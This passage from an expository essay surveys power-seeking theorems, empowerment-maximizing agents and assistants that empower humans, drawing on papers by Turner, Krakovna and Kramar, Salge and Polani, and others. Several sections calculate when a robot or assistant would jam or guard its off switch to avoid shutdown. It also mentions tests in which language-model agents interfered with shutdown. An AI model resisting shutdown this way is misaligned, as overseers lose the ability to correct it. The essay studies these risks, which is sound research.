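Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player has to leave the first room to find most of the treasure. Far more screens are possible outside that room than inside it, so a planner that maximizes the reward of its final screen will leave the room under most reward functions. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the room under any choice of rewards in their setup. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will be easier to retarget and will therefore show stronger power-seeking tendencies.

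The theorem relies on counting rearrangements of a reward setting, so it doesn't apply to an empowerment maximizer, which has no such setting. The agent's preference for options comes from its scoring rule. One could treat the choice of sensors as the setting, but changing the sensors changes which options exist for the agent, not which of them it values.

Trained agents raise another difficulty, because training shapes their goals but doesn't always instill the intended one. In the game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had both fit everything that happened in training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) use the term "training-compatible goal set" for all the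 goals that fit an agent's training.

They then imagine that the agent faces a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Their proof has three steps:

1. Training never tested the rewards of the new states, so any exchange of rewards among these states produces another training-compatible goal.
2. Suppose a goal makes shutdown optimal. The shutdown state pays its reward once, while a state that the agent can revisit pays repeatedly. The shutdown state must therefore carry the larger reward, or carrying on would be better.
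3. Exchange the rewards of the two states, and carrying on becomes better. If there are n such states, each goal that favors shutdown has n partners that favor carrying on.

The share of training-compatible goals that avoid shutdown is then at least n/(n + 1), or 90 percent with nine such states. The number of qualifying states depends on the discount factor γ. When γ is 0.9, a state where the agent can stay forever qualifies if the agent can reach it within 22 steps.

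The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal at all, that each compatible goal is equally likely, and that no reward is negative. The last assumption leaves out agents that lose a point at every step and can therefore gain by shutting down.

### Options as means and as ends

In these theorems, options are a means to an agent's goal, and the goal determines which ones it keeps. For an empowerment maximizer, having options is the goal. The two kinds of agent are like someone saving for a house and a miser, who both avoid losing money, though only the saver ever spends it. A reward maximizer gives up its other options once it can settle in the state it values most, while an empowerment maximizer has no such state to settle for.

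POWER and empowerment rank states alike in one important case. Suppose the world is deterministic, the sensors report its full state, and everything the agent can do from state B has a relabeled counterpart from state A. Then A has at least as much POWER as B under the "most" count. A also has at least as much empowerment at every horizon, since each state the agent can reach from B in n steps has a counterpart it can reach from A in n steps.

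The agreement between empowerment and POWER is not surprising, because the usual argument for empowerment already relies on an average over possible goals. People hope empowerment will prepare an agent for tasks set later, just as a corkscrew is worth owning because of what one may later want to do. POWER makes that average explicit, while empowerment instead counts distinguishable results, which requires no list of goals.

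POWER shares some of empowerment's peculiarities. With uniform rewards, a safe burrow with only one spot has a POWER of 0.5, the same as being dead. A cliff beside the burrow raises this to 2/3, because the agent can now choose to die and some reward functions favor being dead. But POWER treats long-run danger differently. In the field with eight spots and a 10 percent risk of death per step, POWER is 0.68 at γ = 0.9, slightly more than the refuge's 0.67. At γ = 0.99 it falls to 0.53, since a far-sighted agent expects to spend most of its future dead. The refuge has the higher POWER once γ exceeds about 0.917.

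Turner and colleagues raise two objections to empowerment as a rival to their measure, POWER, which small examples can illustrate. Suppose an agent at a hub must move to one of two spokes, return to the hub, and repeat this forever. Its empowerment at the hub is 1 bit at odd horizons and 0 at even ones, so it does not converge as the horizon grows. Its POWER with uniformly distributed rewards converges to 0.58 as γ approaches 1.

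Their other objection is that empowerment can miss control over which path the agent takes. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B, and then ends up in C or D. In one world, A leads only to C and B only to D. In another, the agent chooses freely both times. In both worlds it can reach two states at each step, so its empowerment is 1 bit. But if only A and D give rewards, the agent can collect both only in the world with free choices. Turner and colleagues suggest that counting whole trajectories could fix this, giving 1 bit in the restricted world and 2 bits in the free one. They still consider POWER better suited to such problems, because its definition uses optimal value.

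POWER and empowerment can both exaggerate what an agent can do. Turner and colleagues note that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, although nobody has the power to win at will. They describe a state with an astronomical number of actions, where two valuable results each depend on a single action that the agent will almost certainly never find. POWER counts those results, and so does empowerment if it is calculated from an exact model. Turner and colleagues therefore define a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows. An agent that calculates empowerment from a learned model makes a similar correction.

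### Two states that divide the measures

Suppose state X leads in one step to any of four states where the agent can stay forever. State Y leads to a single intermediate state, and from there to any of nine such states. Rewards are independent and uniformly distributed.

| | X | Y | Y, if the sensors can't tell the nine states apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER, γ close to 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Empowerment, one step | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
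| Empowerment, two or more steps | 2 bits | 3.17 bits | 0 bits |

The forced step barely lowers the return of a far-sighted agent, so the agent's POWER reflects the best of nine draws at Y and the best of four at X. The step lowers a less patient agent's return more. POWER at Y is 0.5 + 0.4γ, which exceeds X's 0.8 only if γ is above 0.75.

A one-step empowerment maximizer chooses X, because nothing it does at Y changes the next reading. This would be the wrong choice for most goals. If γ is close to 1, the best of the 13 final states lies beyond Y 9 times in 13. A two-step horizon corrects the mistake.

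Changing the horizon doesn't help if the agent's sensors can't distinguish the nine states. An agent with a map could still walk through the right one of nine doors in the dark, and whoever set its task might care which door it took. POWER counts that difference because it attaches rewards to states of the world, while empowerment ignores it because it counts only differences the agent's sensors can detect.

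### From reaching goals to having influence

A recent measure of human power also starts from goals, but from a limited list of them. For each goal g, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham take C(g), the probability that a person would reach g if they pursued it, reduced for delay. The person's power in a state is then

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over the candidate goals. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, which makes reliable success count for more. With ζ = 2, two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50 percent chance each give 0 bits. POWER assumes that the agent acts optimally. Heitzig and Potham instead use a model of how the person would really behave.

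Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect this measure to empowerment. Their setting has a person, who holds one of N equally likely goals, and a robot, which doesn't know the goal but affects what the person's actions do. The link between the measures is goal revelation, the information in bits that the sequence of events reveals about which goal the person was pursuing. They prove that

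B ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actual behavior ≤ empowerment

where B is a minimum that depends on I. They use closed-loop empowerment over the whole trajectory. The information from actual behavior is the directed information from the person's actions to the states that follow.

Each inequality has a short explanation. If the person usually reaches their goal, an observer who guesses the goal from the outcome will usually be right, so the outcome must carry information about the goal. The goal can affect the outcome only through the person's actions, so the outcome can't carry more information about the goal than it does about the actions. And empowerment is the most information the outcome could carry about the actions under any way of choosing them, so it is at least as large as the amount carried under the person's actual behavior.

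The minimum comes from Fano's inequality, which relates errors in guessing to missing information. If e = 1 − 2^I/N, and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e, then

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

with B set to 0 when e reaches the error rate of random guessing. Suppose there are two goals, and the person reaches whichever they pursue 90 percent of the time. When they fail, they fail in the same way for both goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow ζ to be 1, in which case e is 0.1 and B is 0.53 bits. With ζ at 2, e rises to 0.19 and B falls to 0.30 bits. Actual goal revelation is 0.9 bits, because failure erases the message just as death did in the field.

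The chain doesn't hold in reverse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two ways the robot could set up an interface for a person with four possible goals and three steps to act. In one, the person can flip any of seven switches that affect none of the goals. They have eight choices at each step, counting doing nothing, which gives 512 trajectories, or 9 bits of empowerment. In the other, the person can reach any goal at any of the three steps, or none, which gives 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits. Empowerment is much higher with the useless switches, and adding more of them widens the gap without limit. The original measure, which depends only on the final state, is also higher with the switches, at 6 bits against 2.32.

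The information people send through their actual behavior doesn't necessarily reveal their goals either. Someone who flips switches at random, whatever their goal, sends plenty of information about their actions but none about their goal. If people pursue their goals without any randomness, all the information they send through their actions is about the goal.

Goal revelation doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose the robot swaps two buttons, so that pursuing either goal produces the outcome meant for the other. An observer can still work out the goal from the outcome, and revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. Of these quantities, only success in reaching goals guarantees a minimum for all the others.

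POWER with uniform rewards would have the same problem with the switches. Seven switches have 128 settings the agent can stay in, which gives a POWER of 0.992 when γ is close to 1, compared with 0.83 for the start and the four goals. Empowerment therefore shares this problem with any measure that treats all states alike, because such a measure assumes nothing about which differences matter. A user can correct POWER by choosing a distribution that rewards only the four goals. With empowerment, the user can supply that information only through the choice of sensors.

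Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. Every state had eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a goal. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the minimum B 0.274, and the inequalities held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment and revelation ranked the states of an environment similarly, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.75. The average correlation between revelation and B was 0.62.

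Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8 percent of environments, and revelation and B did so in 41.8 percent. Two unrelated scores would agree on the best of 50 states only 2 percent of the time, so agreement is fairly strong in these worlds, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare it to a coin flip. The correlation between empowerment and revelation fell as the worlds grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes to 0.70 with eight. The simulations included no useless switches or swapped buttons, and the researchers note that either could eliminate the agreement.

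They disclose that a language model drafted the text, derivations and code, and that one of them steered and revised the work. The small cases above are easy to check by hand. The proofs assume that everyone observes the full state, and the values depend on which goals are on the list.

### How far the theorems reach

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power helps with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it no matter what they must give up. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity needs the much stronger premise that a wide range of agents would seek enough power to disempower people permanently.

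This defense doesn't apply to a pure empowerment maximizer, which has no other values to weigh against gaining more options. Only its horizon and sensors limit it, and a designer who wanted a more capable agent would extend both.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that a preference for keeping options open doesn't establish this. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An empowerment maximizer can bring about more results when people dependably do what it asks, and fewer when they act unpredictably or get in its way. It could therefore have reason to keep some people around and obstruct others.

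In another objection, Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around but never leave. Each state might be a different way of counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor it over both rooms. If agents would go there, people could make them safe by offering them a Dreamland. If sophisticated agents would instead see that its states are much the same, the number of states shows little about whether they would accept shutdown.

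Defenders of the theorems could reply that we should count only the states that plausible goals distinguish, and that no designer would reward one way of counting sheep over another. This is reasonable, but it adds an assumption about goals. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that nobody can show agents to be power-seeking in a troubling sense without more substantial assumptions of this kind. An empowerment maximizer, however, would go to Dreamland. If its sensors distinguished 1,000 states there, it would score almost 10 bits and have little reason to regret giving up the rooms.

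Thorstad's last objection is to the count itself, because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and it isn't luck that he lacks the reverse preference. Likewise, he argues, an agent that can learn values from reasonably good training data is unlikely to end up with an arbitrary rearrangement of them.

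Krakovna and Kramar's earlier result partly answers this. Their exchanges affect only rewards that training never tested, so the training behavior can't rule any of them out. But Krakovna and Kramar still assume that each compatible goal is equally likely, and a learner might favor goals that extend its training in a sensible way. As evidence of such learning, Thorstad reports that a language model refused, when he asked, to give people tumors to speed up a cure for cancer, but a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act.

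The objection applies to an agent that learns from empowerment as a reward. Such an agent could learn to stay in the middle of rooms, for example, if it had scored well there, and then do the same in a room with no exits. The objection doesn't apply to an agent that calculates its empowerment and acts on the result, because that agent's preference for options doesn't depend on which goal it acquired.

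*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between the theorems and their critics. It defends a version of instrumental convergence close to that of Turner and colleagues, but argues that theorems with substantial assumptions about goals or environments give it only limited support. It also argues that instrumental convergence is of limited use for predicting the behavior of future agents, but that predictions become more reliable if those agents can gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

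More recent work has not settled whether results about optimal agents apply to trained ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says researchers have proved or measured power-seeking only for optimal policies, for learned goals under assumptions like those of Krakovna and Kramar, and in small simulated worlds. It leaves open whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a cost. It also cites Turner's own caution that reward is not what trained policies optimize.

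## Being switched off, and raising someone else's control

Guckelsberger and Salge acknowledge that a robot maintaining its empowerment would try to hinder anyone shutting it down. They don't calculate when it would do so, which depends on its model of the world, its horizon and what it would lose by resisting.

### When a robot would resist

Suppose a robot can move to any of eight spots in one step. Its sensor reports its spot or, when the robot is off, a single "off" reading. If the robot is sure to stay on, its one-step empowerment is 3 bits. If its owner will press the off switch at the next step with probability q, whatever the robot does, its empowerment falls to 3(1 − q) bits, just as the risk of death lowered the score in the field. When q is one half, the robot has 1.5 bits of empowerment if it leaves the switch alone and 3 bits if it jams the switch beforehand, so a robot that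 maximizes empowerment jams it.

Resistance may reduce the robot's options. Suppose it can stop its owner only by standing guard beside the switch, where it can reach just two spots and scores 1 bit. It stands guard only if q is above two thirds. When q is 10 percent, it leaves because leaving scores 2.7 bits, even though its owner will almost certainly switch it off within 50 steps. The agent that walked into the deadly field made the same mistake, but here the mistake benefits the owner, who can still switch the robot off.

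The robot can resist being switched off without perceiving the switch, as long as its model includes a link between its own actions and the chance of shutdown. If it has learned that it is switched off less often in the cellar, it has a reason to go there, even if it has never detected a switch or an owner. But if the risk is the same everywhere, all the scores fall by the same factor and the robot has no reason to act on it. If its model leaves out shutdown, the risk doesn't affect its behavior.

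The robot's reason to resist being switched off also depends on whether it expects to be switched back on. Suppose its owner dependably switches it off at 11 p.m. and on again at 7 a.m. The score depends on the sensor reading at the end of the horizon, so a robot with a 12-hour horizon expects to be off at that point whenever it calculates its score between 11 a.m. and 7 p.m. It has a reason to jam the switch during those hours, but not later in the evening. With a 24-hour horizon, the robot is always on at the end, so a night off doesn't lower its score. If the chance of a restart were only 90 percent, the score would be 2.7 bits instead of 3, and the robot would again have a reason to resist.

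When more time lets a robot reach more places, being switched off lowers its score even if it is certain to be restarted. On the open grid, a robot that is off for two of its five steps can reach 25 cells instead of 61, so its score falls from 5.93 to 4.64 bits.

A short horizon can make resistance impossible. A robot that looks five steps ahead and is ten steps from the switch won't detect a permanent shutdown until it is too late to reach the switch and prevent it. All its actions then score 0, so rushing to the switch scores no better than sitting still.

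The nearest simulated case is a robot with a safety mechanism that turns it off whenever a person comes within a fixed distance. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) maps the robot's empowerment at each position, using 2,000 random predictions of how the person might move over three steps. The score was 0 inside the shutdown zone and low just outside it. When the model predicted the person's direction, the robot could keep a higher score close to the person by staying behind them. A robot that followed these scores would avoid shutdown by keeping its distance, without disabling the safety mechanism.

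Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that some language-model agents interfered with shutdown mechanisms in some setups, but nobody had trained those models to maximize empowerment.

### A replacement for Asimov's laws

Salge and Polani mapped these scores as part of a proposal that gives the person's control a value too. They started from the Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. A robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm, it must obey humans unless this breaks the first law, and it must protect itself unless this breaks either of the others. Salge and Polani agree with the intention but think that robots can't apply laws written in ordinary language, since even lawyers argue about what counts as harm. They propose three quantities that a robot could calculate instead:

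| Quantity | Information runs from | To | Intended to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot empowerment | The robot's actions | The robot's sensors | Self-preservation (third law) |
| Human empowerment | The person's actions | The person's sensors | Protection of the person (first law) |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's actions | The robot's sensors | Responsiveness to the person (second law) |

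In all three cases, the robot chooses its own actions to raise the value. Salge and Polani don't claim that the three quantities together give a complete account of ethical behavior.

They illustrate human empowerment with a laser beam that a person can't cross but that doesn't harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and opens the way, but only if the person is close enough to get past the beam within the horizon. It is low when the robot stands right next to the person, because the robot is then in the way.

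Transfer empowerment keeps the robot from drifting away from the person, since the other two quantities often don't depend on where the robot is. In the simulation with the safety mechanism, transfer empowerment was highest in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance, where a single step by the person could decide whether the robot stopped. In another simulation, the robot copied the person's movements whenever it could see the person, and transfer empowerment was high wherever the robot had a clear view. Any dependable response raises transfer empowerment, so people could learn what effect each of their movements has and use the movements as commands.

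Salge and Polani point out that control over a shared quantity is limited. In the ring, the person gains control over the robot's position exactly where the robot begins to lose it. The two terms therefore conflict over the off switch. Suppose the robot adds up its own empowerment with weight w and the transfer empowerment with weight v. A working switch lets the owner decide whether the robot's sensor reads "off", which is 1 bit of transfer. In the first example above, the robot compares

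leaving the switch alone: 3(1 − q)w + v

jamming it: 3w

and leaves it alone only if v is greater than 3qw. If the owner has a 10 percent chance of pressing the switch, v has to be at least 0.3 times w. If the owner is certain to press it, v has to be three times w. The more likely the owner is to use the switch, the weaker its protection.

Somebody therefore has to choose the weights. Salge and Polani argue that a strict ranking like Asimov's wouldn't work, because actions nearly always differ slightly in their effect on human empowerment, and that difference would override everything else. They also think it gives the wrong answer in extreme cases, such as when a robot could save every other robot on Earth by scratching one person. They conjecture that human empowerment over a long enough horizon would make the other two quantities unnecessary, because a robot that keeps itself working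 can help the person later, and one that responds dependably extends what the person can do. Nobody had tested the conjecture when they wrote, and it relies on a model that can predict the distant future.

### A companion in a dungeon

The idea had already been tried in a game. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), wanted computer-controlled companions that would help a player in games whose rules might change, so that designers wouldn't have to script each situation. Their companion chooses the action with the highest value of

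0.5 E[player's empowerment] + 0.3 E[transfer] + 0.2 E[companion's empowerment]

where E[…] is the average over what the player might do next. Transfer runs the other way here, from the companion's actions to the player's sensors. Guckelsberger and his colleagues set the weights by experiment. Salge and Polani later preferred the direction from the person to the robot, because the other one rewards a robot for taking control away from the person.

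The testbed was a simple dungeon game in which characters take turns to move, shoot or wait. The companion looked two turns ahead and perceived only what was close by. When an enemy was about to kill the player, the companion shot the enemy, as long as the player's empowerment had any weight. A companion that considered only its own empowerment stayed out of corridors, where it had few moves, but with a weight of at least 0.3 on transfer empowerment, it followed the player through. Leu and colleagues had seen a similar problem in 2013, when a physical robot programmed to follow a person while keeping its empowerment high avoided a narrow passage between them.

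Guckelsberger and colleagues report two failures and a fix for each. At first, the companion protected the player only if it looked more steps ahead than the player had health points left. An injured character in the game can do everything a healthy one can until its health reaches zero, so the player's empowerment didn't fall until death was close enough for the companion to foresee. The researchers changed the companion's model so that a character's actions fail more often as its health declines, reaching half the time at half health. The companion then protects the player from injury as well as from death.

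The other failure was that the companion sometimes fled from the player, because it considered all the player's actions equally likely, including shooting the companion. The researchers added a correction they call trust, which removes from the companion's predictions any player action that would probably reduce its empowerment to zero. The same correction would keep a robot from jamming its off switch, because the robot would calculate as if its owner never pressed the switch. That works only while the robot's model is wrong, and a robot that learned from experience would eventually correct the model.

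In the last scenario, two enemies threatened both the companion and the player. The companion first escaped, letting the player take a hit, and then killed the player's attacker before the player died. When the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself to save the player. It followed the same rule in both cases, so it didn't need separate instructions for when to give up its life. But the researchers tested only a few scenarios, which they designed themselves, and no human players judged how good the companion was.

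### Helping without knowing the goal

Later researchers dropped the assistant's own empowerment and kept only the person's. This approach is attractive because the assistant can help without first working out what the person is trying to do. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) estimated the person's empowerment by simulating random sequences of actions, which is practical only in fairly small worlds.

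Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the simulations with learning. They used effective empowerment, which is the information that the person's actual behavior sends to the future, instead of the most that it could send. Their program learns φ, a list of numbers that describes the present state and the actions of both parties, and ψ, a list that describes a possible future state. It trains the two so that their product is large when that future tends to follow. The assistant's reward is

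r = (φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R)) · ψ(g)

where a_R is the assistant's action, a_H is the person's and g is a future state. The second term, φ′, makes the prediction without knowing what the person did. The reward is therefore high when the person's action makes a difference to what happens. If a future was 50 percent likely before one knew the person's action and is certain afterwards, an exactly trained program gives a reward equivalent to 1 bit. The program alternates between collecting experience, improving its predictions and training the assistant on the reward.

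This reward, like the single-agent reward that depends on actual behavior, is zero for a person who always walks to the same desk, however many rooms are open to them. Until the person starts using the other doors, an assistant trained on it gets no reward for keeping them unlocked.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. Their method, called Empower, works on finished programs:

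1. Pick a random point in a program.
2. Use a language model to calculate how probable the text after that point is, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
3. Find the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest exactly that stretch and then stop.

The assistant learns to write what is obvious and leave the next real decision to the programmer. This relates to empowerment because the information a person's next token sends to the future can't exceed the uncertainty about that token. Where the text is predictable, the programmer loses little influence by letting the assistant write it. But the method never measures how much control the programmer has afterwards, so it is closer to a rule about confidence than to a calculation of empowerment.

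For the simulated tests, Ellis and colleagues trained three assistants of 8 to 14 billion parameters on solutions to 4,138 programming-contest questions. They set the probability threshold at about 80 percent. A larger language model, Gemma-3-27B, played the programmer on 554 new problems. Empower raised Gemma's success rate by an average of 192 percent over a baseline trained without the threshold rule. Gemma had also written the training solutions, which may have helped the assistants predict what it would type, but Empower still had a higher success rate than the baselines when another model played the programmer.

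In the human study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone and then with each of two assistants in random order. The threshold here was much looser, at about 6 percent, and the rival was an untrained version of the same model that could suggest at most 20 tokens. The results were:

| | Empower | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
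| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference was statistically significant (p = 0.015). Participants also found Empower's suggestions more relevant 61 percent of the time, but with 18 people that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The study shows that people like an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner. Any other rule for making fewer and shorter suggestions might have pleased them as much, so the study can't show that empowerment is the reason for the preference.

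Ellis and colleagues warn that someone could train an assistant to empower itself, making it a general power-seeking agent, but argue that their own method doesn't carry this risk. Raising the person's empowerment has a different weakness, seen in the useless switches in the 2026 chain of bounds. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who compared the measures, don't claim that any of them is a safe objective by itself.

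### The person who isn't being helped

An assistant usually works near people other than the one it serves. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied how an assistant affects a bystander in a 5-by-5 grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, which then reappears somewhere else. The assistant can move boxes but doesn't know either goal. Yang and colleagues trained one version to maximize the user's effective empowerment over three steps, and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than it would have been under an assistant that acted at random.

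The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The bystander lost empowerment in the following shares of them:

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

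The two objectives differed significantly only for the two stronger assistants. In the last row, the assistant that inferred goals froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment maximizer had less reason to freeze it, because its calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

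The empowerment maximizer did harm in other ways. In one layout, an assistant that couldn't pull boxes pushed some toward the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user.

In the corner case, whether the assistant counts as disempowering depends on the comparison. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander by accident, so one that leaves the box alone counts as disempowering, even though the bystander is no worse off than with no assistant at all. The definition also counts any decrease, however small. If the experiment applied it as written, an assistant with no systematic effect would lower the bystander's empowerment in roughly half the layouts by chance. We therefore can't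 conclude from rates between 27 and 56 percent that empowering the user usually harms the bystander. The freezing at 96 percent is well beyond chance, and the blocked goal is a clear example of harm, however often it occurs.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which harm must occur. Suppose that, over a run, the assistant takes actions that help the user but harm the bystander, and takes four more of them than the random assistant would, counting later actions for less. If each one lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.5 bits, and everything else the assistant does raises it by at most 1 bit in total, the bystander loses overall, because 4 × 0.5 is more than 1. The theorem is little more than this arithmetic, but it shows that harm depends on the assistant's choices as well as the layout.

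One remedy is to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In a preliminary test on 110 layouts, the assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106. That share is far higher than in the main experiment, so these layouts may not be typical. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. As with Salge and Polani's three quantities, someone has to choose the weights, and the assistant needs to know what actions each bystander can take.

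### Control that belongs to someone else

Unlike an animal that seeks control for itself, an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment makes choices whose consequences fall on someone else. Faults in the measure therefore endanger that person. An assistant with a one-step horizon would put the person in the field instead of the refuge, and one with a horizon of a few minutes would try to stop the person from being anesthetized. Neither would have a reason to keep a completely paralyzed patient's ventilator running.

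Better sensors and a longer horizon would help in some of these cases. Salge and Polani note that which of the person's abilities the robot protects depends on which human senses are modeled. They also compare short-horizon assistance with lawmaking, where governments restrict what people may do now to prevent greater damage later, for example to the environment. A robot would need a very long horizon to take the benefit of such a restriction into account.

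An assistant can still use empowerment to detect that a person is in danger, as when the enemies closed in on the player. But the assistant's own survival is now worth protecting only as long as the person benefits, so its drive resembles an organism's drive to stay alive much less. Natural selection also no longer corrects the drive's mistakes. It corrects them in animals because those that risk their lives too freely leave fewer offspring, but an assistant that risks its user's life can go on to another user.

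People would have to do the correcting, so they need to be able to switch the assistant off. Suppose a person can bring about eight different results with the assistant's help and two without it. A working off switch adds a ninth result, so the person's empowerment is 3.17 bits with the switch and 3 bits without it, and the assistant has a reason to keep the switch working. But if the person presses it and can't turn the assistant on again, their empowerment falls to 1 bit. If the assistant expects this to happen at the next step with probability q, the person's expected empowerment with the switch left alone is 3.17(1 − q) + q bits. That is less than 3 once q exceeds about 8 percent, and the assistant would then jam the switch to keep the person from giving up options. If the person could turn it on again within the horizon, switching it off would barely reduce their empowerment, and the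 assistant would have little or no reason to interfere.
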